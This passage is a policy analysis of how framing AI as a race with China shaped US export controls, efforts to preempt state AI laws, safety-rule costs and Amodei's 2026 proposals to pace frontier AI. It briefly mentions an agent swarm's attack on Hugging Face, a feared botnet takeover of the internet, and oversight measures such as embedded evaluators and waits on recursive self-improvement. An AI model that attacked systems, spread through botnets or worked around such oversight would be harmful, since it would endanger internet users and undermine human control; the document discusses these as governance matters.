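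Critics say the controls will backfire by making China self-sufficient. The controls did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. China has also spent more on the industry since the controls began, including a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. But Beijing had already been subsidising chipmakers for years, and the spending has not solved its main technical problem, which is that the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and it cannot sell them to China. In 2023 Huawei surprised Washington by releasing a phone with an advanced chip that a Chinese factory had made without such a machine, but producing these chips cheaply and in large numbers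 has been much harder.

The argument about self-sufficiency is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on chipmaking equipment, because a chip ban increases demand for Chinese substitutes, while an equipment ban limits how many of them factories can make. Even if the chip controls sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, resuming sales did not reverse those efforts. Jacob Feldgoise of the think tank CSET says Beijing had largely refused H200 deliveries before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing might have been more willing to rely on Nvidia if Washington had not cut off the company's chips in 2022.

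The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the November 2026 rule took effect, and China's account of the meeting still included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Neither agreement required anyone to open a data centre to inspectors or stop training a model. If controls make cooperation harder, as Jeffrey Ding expects, the damage would probably appear in negotiations over such requirements, which have barely begun.

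### Where the framing mattered

Trump's refusal to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China is the best evidence that belief in a race influenced policy. He refused even though Nvidia wanted the sales, he liked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and he wanted a trade deal. Since 2022, the Biden and Trump administrations have both treated an American lead as a goal that limits what companies may sell. But ordinary military caution towards a rival would also explain these decisions, without any belief in a contest between democracy and authoritarianism.

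Within that limit, trade bargaining explains the timing of the looser decisions better than any theory of the AI race. The evidence is strongest for the H20 decision, because two cabinet members publicly described that decision as part of a trade deal. The evidence for the H200 is more circumstantial, because Trump's decision followed both a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, and either could have persuaded him. Government income was probably a minor motive, since 25 per cent of $2.4 billion is only $600 million.

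In November 2026, fear of losing technology to China outweighed Lutnick's fear of a trade war, but only after a scandal had made delay embarrassing. Trump had apparently approved action twice by August, using much the same arguments, but nothing had happened.

The effect of the ideological framing is hardest to assess in the most important decision, the chip controls of October 2022. The officials who designed them may have expected transformative AI and feared what an authoritarian government would do with it. They may also have wanted to keep supercomputers away from weapons designers. Both motives lead to nearly the same rule, and the government has not released the internal memos that could show which mattered more.

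## Has the framing changed decisions on safety rules and slowing down?

Talk of a race with China worked against Nvidia's commercial interests in the debate over chip sales, but it usually suits AI companies in debates over safety rules, because a rule that might help China would also cost them money. Politicians who oppose such a rule may be worried about China, sympathetic to the companies, or both, so the framing's influence is harder to isolate than it was with chip sales.

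### The attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. That month Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In a statement quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Supporters of the ban also complained that companies would struggle with 50 different sets of state rules, an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China.

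Not everyone who voted for the ban had weighed these arguments. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said after the House vote that she had not known the ban was in the bill.

In the Senate, the ban met objections that had little to do with China. Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican and a harsh critic of Beijing, wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. She negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

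Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also wants America to stay ahead of China, had campaigned publicly against the ban. People could evidently see AI as a contest with China without believing that state laws would make America lose.

President Trump tried again in November, writing that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". When Congress still did not act, he signed an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy, but it also criticized a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which the administration saw as forcing political bias into AI. Its proposal for a federal law left child-safety rules to the states, which addressed one of the objections from July.

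Trump also argued that China is unified because only President Xi has a vote there, and that America therefore had to be unified too. This is an odd argument in a contest between political systems, because following it would mean copying the rival.

State politicians went ahead with their own AI laws anyway. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, soon after Trump's order. It is similar to SB 53, the frontier AI law that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed in September. Illinois had passed a narrower law in August that banned therapy by AI.

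The blogger Scott Alexander summarises what the Californian and New York bills ask of the largest developers in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The companies should:

- publish a safety policy and the rules their models are supposed to follow;
- test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, for instance by hacking critical infrastructure or creating biological weapons;
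- tell the government if the answer is yes, or if something of the kind happens during testing;
- not punish employees who report violations.

Both states considered stricter laws than the ones they adopted. Newsom vetoed California's in 2024, and Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. AI companies had lobbied against the stricter versions. But companies also lobby against expensive rules in industries where China is no threat, so the lobbying alone does not show that the race with China led to weaker laws.

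*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the broader claim that the arms-race story limits what American regulators attempt at home and reduces international efforts to statements of principle. The Senate vote counts against a strong version of the domestic claim. A weaker version is more plausible, because Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier AI and the state laws mostly require companies to disclose information.

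### What safety rules cost

Opponents of safety rules usually assume they would use up America's lead. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

Alexander tried to estimate the cost in November 2025. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run the kind of tests these laws require. He guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to that cost.

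People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He thought the next round of rules, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location, might add another 1 per cent. If America can train a model ten times the size of China's best, a 2 per cent cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

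The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each doubling of America's compute advantage adds a little over three months to its lead. If that is right, America would lose very little time by adopting such rules.

| Change | America's compute advantage over China, starting at 10 | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone (0.1 per cent) | 9.99 | About 3 hours |
| The lab workers' estimate (1 per cent) | 9.9 | A day and a half |
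| With the next round of rules (2 per cent) | 9.8 | 3 days |
| Costs ten times the lab workers' estimate (10 per cent) | 9 | 15 days |
| Large-scale chip exports to China | 2 | Seven and a half months |

The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress that Alexander cites. Anyone whose main concern was the lead should therefore worry far more about chip sales than about SB 53. Sacks opposed safety regulation and worked to loosen export controls. He may sincerely believe that selling chips keeps other countries dependent on America, but his record is hard to reconcile with the idea that every month of the lead matters.

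Alexander has long supported work on AI safety, and his figures are rough. The training cost was a forecast. If one run cost only $2.5 billion, $25 million of testing would be 1 per cent of that. Skilled testers are also scarce, so a company might have to take engineers away from other work. Even so, his estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion about the present laws.

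If a law delayed the release of every new model by a month, and the developer could do nothing useful with the model in the meantime, America would lose up to a month of its lead, however little the law cost in dollars. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no such delay, though a later law might.

The argument about China is also stronger against some rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Under Colorado's 2024 law, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions would have to check the AI for discrimination every year and let people appeal. Alexander thinks such duties would scare small organisations away from using AI at all. That would slow adoption, the area where China competes best, and a larger compute advantage might not make up for it.

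Some safety rules could even help America keep its lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models' parameters from theft, and devices that reveal a chip's location would make smuggling harder. Alexander adds that modest rules now might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. These benefits are speculative. For example, a company could report its security measures without improving them.

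### Amodei's call to slow down

America would give up much more if it deliberately slowed its progress. Amodei (2026) proposed such a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he was convinced because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, as it became increasingly able to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

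His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance. Some of this would need government help, since competitors who coordinate can run into legal trouble.
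3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much from the failures of the weak models of that time. But he now believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

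He also set the condition that the slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, so he paired it with chip controls and measures against theft and distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was then preparing to go public. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to slow AI.

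### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump answered the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump gave several reasons besides the race in the following days, and most would apply without China, so the race may not have settled his decision. He told a conference by telephone that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". Someone who believed that would refuse to slow down even if China had no AI labs. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. He also claimed that the government already had enormous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, according to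 Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!*.

Trump also used China to discredit opponents. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He was grouping people worried about their electricity bills with people worried about rogue agents, and suggesting that both were helping an enemy.

Sacks's objection to the proposed slowdown relied little on China. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would handicap newer rivals. He told the labs that they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that their real fear was being sued when their products did damage. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, also dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI companies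 agreed to train more slowly.

*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a partisan article in The Dossier, raises the more serious objection that nobody could check what happened inside Chinese data centres, so an agreement would slow only America. It compares this with the Paris climate agreement, under which it says the United States cut back while China carried on. The objection is a reason to refuse an agreement that inspectors could not check. It is a weaker argument against research into ways of checking one, and it does not apply to limits that America could adopt alone and drop if China caught up.

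### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

Two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump accepted two milder measures. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (Trump calls AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" means fake.) Under the accord, companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei later said it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It did not adopt his limits on speed.

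Talks with China had begun earlier. At their May summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails", which Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, counts among the summit's few concrete results. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened American officials into talking. If so, the officials changed their behaviour in response to a specific danger without changing how they talked about the race.

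The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted the US and China to discuss moderating the speed of AI development at a September session, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. At the Washington summit later that month, the two governments went less far, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. China's foreign ministry did not adopt Trump's new name for the technology, but said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

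As Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put America's lead at a year or more, perhaps two, and gave this as a reason not to share much with China. Most estimates put the lead at six or seven months, so if Trump is right, America has about twice as much time for caution as they suggest. Sacks had argued that America couldn't risk slowing down because its lead was so short. Trump also opposed slowing down, but because he thought the lead was too long to give up, so its length doesn't seem to be what decides the matter.

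The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. In its account, China called for more coordination to manage the risks of AI and keep it under human control, and did not mention chips. By then the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore the incident channel, and it remained unclear what the channel would cover and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

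According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the two governments also agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. This extends Biden and Xi's 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but neither government has said what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

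Trump told other Pacific leaders the same day that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. He then rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). A channel for reporting accidents is compatible with that position because it does not slow anyone's AI development.

### How much slowdown the lead allows

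In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace frontier AI. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with it.

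The speed limit is a waiting period. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before letting that model work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. People would use that time to study the new model before it helped build the next one.

A 90-day wait would cost much less than 90 days of progress, because the company would carry on with its previous model. If research goes k times as fast with the new model, the time lost is:

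**waiting period × (1 − 1/k)**

| How much the new model speeds up research (k) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The wait has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei is most worried. It could also use up the lead over China. A company that produced three such models a year, each speeding up research by half, would lose about 90 days a year if it had to wait 90 days for each one. At that rate, a lead of six and a half months would last a little over two years if China did not slow down.

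Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. No incident prompted the training delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the top American labs usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year.

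His remark shows that American competitors threaten an individual company more than Chinese ones do. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. America's lead over China depends on the best American model, so it does not shrink if Anthropic falls behind Google. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

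America as a whole could not slow down by as much as Amodei wants just by using up its lead. He hopes for an extra year or two, and the lead is about six months. Either China would have to slow down too, or America would have to extend its lead first.

ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down to some extent even without an agreement, because its labs benefit from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after the price has fallen. Without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. As they approached the American frontier, they would have less to copy, so catching up would become harder.

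The effect of a slowdown would depend on how America did it. If its labs kept building but held each model back for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the true gap might stay the same or grow. But Chinese models would look closer to the American models on sale, and some customers might switch to them.

Limiting compute would shrink the lead more, but even halving it would leave some of the lead intact. If American labs gave up half their compute, their 16-fold advantage would fall to eightfold. By the Institute for Progress's estimates, an eightfold advantage would keep them a little under ten months ahead, or about three months after allowing for distillation. With distillation, they would have to give up three-quarters of their compute to lose the lead entirely.

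These estimates assume that the amount China gains from distillation stays the same, which it may not. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, America has more room to slow down without losing its lead. Spies could still steal a model that a company was holding back.

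Chip controls matter for the same reason. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are aimed at China. Anthropic's *2028* paper called for a commanding American lead, which is consistent with its chief executive's call for a slowdown if the lead is used to gain time for safety work. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, also recommends that America extend its lead, to gain more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. The researchers are not sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, and would do it only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

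A lead in AI helps with safety only if someone eventually uses it to slow down. No American official has said how large a lead would be enough to justify a slowdown, so a government that had adopted the controls could always wait for a larger one.

### What voters want

Trump's position may not be the popular one. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. The firm works mostly for left-leaning clients, and its question forced respondents to choose, which can make their views look firmer than they are.

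When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, only 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important that the United States lead the world in AI. Many people probably want both the lead and strict rules, and would resent having to give up either.

A larger study tested preferences without mentioning China. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each person chose one proposal from each of several pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects the choice.

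Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, roughly four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest of any country's. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too weak to be distinguished from chance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and war, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

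Only an experiment that varies the framing could show whether framing changes minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports such an experiment, run in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, some read a warning about an arms race, and some read an appeal to common humanity. They then rated two statements: that America should invest more in military AI, and that it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

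Most of the messages had little effect, but the warning about an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and it asked about weapons and military rivalry, not safety rules or a contest between democracy and authoritarianism. No published experiment seems to have tested whether framing AI as that ideological contest makes people more willing to give up safety rules.

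### Where China limited the choice

The China argument failed to persuade the Senate to block state AI laws in 2025, even though members of both parties wanted to beat China. It probably helped to justify Trump's December order against such laws, but he had other reasons to sign it, and the order did not stop New York from enacting one.

His refusal to slow down a year later is better evidence that the race mattered. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a slowdown in September 2026, so his refusal doesn't fit the usual suspicion that politicians mention China to please AI companies. He still gave some weight to business, since Nvidia opposed a slowdown and he called the AI boom a "Golden Goose". But he accepted auditors and a channel to Beijing, which did not reduce America's lead, and rejected the measures that would. He had made a similar distinction on chips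 when he allowed the H200 and refused the Blackwell.

The framing also limits what advocates of safety ask for. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He adds that AI has great benefits and that he thinks people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger measures, asks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show whether fear of China is what stops him from supporting a pause, or whether China matters less to his position than it appears to.
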